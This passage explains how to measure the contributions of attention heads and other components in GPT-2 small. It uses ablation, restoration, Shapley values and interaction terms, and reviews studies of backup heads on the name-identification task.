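Each component has its own fixed a and b, apart from a small adjustment to a for true and false statements. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative b, so they contributed more as the key signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task followed such a line, and all seven had a negative slope.

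This is good evidence against a hidden switch that turns backups on when something breaks, but weaker evidence that there are no true backups. If a is 0.3 and b is −0.3, the component contributes nothing in the intact model (a dose of 1) and 0.3 when the signal is neutral (a dose of 0). Most people would call that a backup, even though it fits the line perfectly. The line describes how the response grows, but we also need the component's contribution in the intact model to tell whether it was idle, helping or opposing. The result holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and setting an activation to zero can fall well outside that range.

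### Either one, or both

Simple logic explains the gap between removal and restoration. Suppose two components, A and B, support a task on which the model scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. In one model, either component is enough for success. In another, success requires both. In a third, each component adds half a point regardless of the other.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
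|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, removing one changes nothing, and removing both eliminates the effect. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the effect, so adding the two losses counts it twice. Restoring one component to a model that has neither recovers the whole effect in the first case and none of it in the second.

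In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection "OR" if only restoration detected it, "AND" if only removal did, and "ADDER" if both did. Cutting one connection in an OR group had little effect, while cutting one in an AND group did about as much damage as cutting two. On the name task, OR groups almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND groups joined heads with different functions.

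The Shapley value is a well-known way to divide a joint effect among its contributors. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Starting with no components, one adds them in some order and records how much the score rises when each arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Two components have only two orders, so if v is the score with a given set present,

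Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either is enough, this is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. If both are needed, it is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. B has the same value as A in each case.

The two Shapley values add up to 1, which corrects the missing effect in the first model and the double counting in the second. But A gets the same value, ½, in both models, even though they would respond in opposite ways to losing it. A also gets ½ in the third model, where the components do not interact. The formula averages the effect of restoring A to an empty model with the effect of removing it from a full one, which hides any difference between the two.

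A separate number for the interaction brings it back:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction is −1 if either head alone is enough, +1 if both are needed, and 0 if each adds half. Someone deciding whether A is safe to remove needs either both the interaction and the Shapley value or just the result of removing A.

Interactions between heads can even reverse the sign of an ablation's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 118 heads outside Wang's group of 26 lowered GPT-2's logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 after the 26 had been ablated. No single number would correctly describe the importance of the 118 heads in both cases.

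### Sixty-seven million experiments

As with the kangaroo rats at Portal, each added component doubles the number of combinations to test, so n components have 2ⁿ combinations. The 26 heads in the name task have about 67 million, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the score for every combination.

Sampling some of the combinations helps, but can miss the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads accounted for everything the model used. They removed sets of heads from both the full model and a version in which only the 26 were active, then compared how the two performed. The two performed alike when the researchers chose sets at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they built up sets one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent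 of the original logit difference.

Gong and colleagues reduce the number of tests by starting from a group of heads already known to matter, such as the three name movers. They ablate each of the other 141 heads twice, once with the group present and once without it, which takes fewer than 300 runs over the test sentences. The heads whose effect grows most when the group is removed are the most likely backups. When heads were ranked by this growth, a randomly chosen backup placed above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking that used only the intact model.

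They also proved that the second set of ablations is sometimes unavoidable, because a completely idle backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed. No score built from those measurements can distinguish them.

The method still depends on knowing which group to remove. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking was slightly worse than chance at identifying the backups. It was also much weaker beyond the eight documented backups. In 11 of 12 further tests on other groups of heads and other prompts, heads with higher scores tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.
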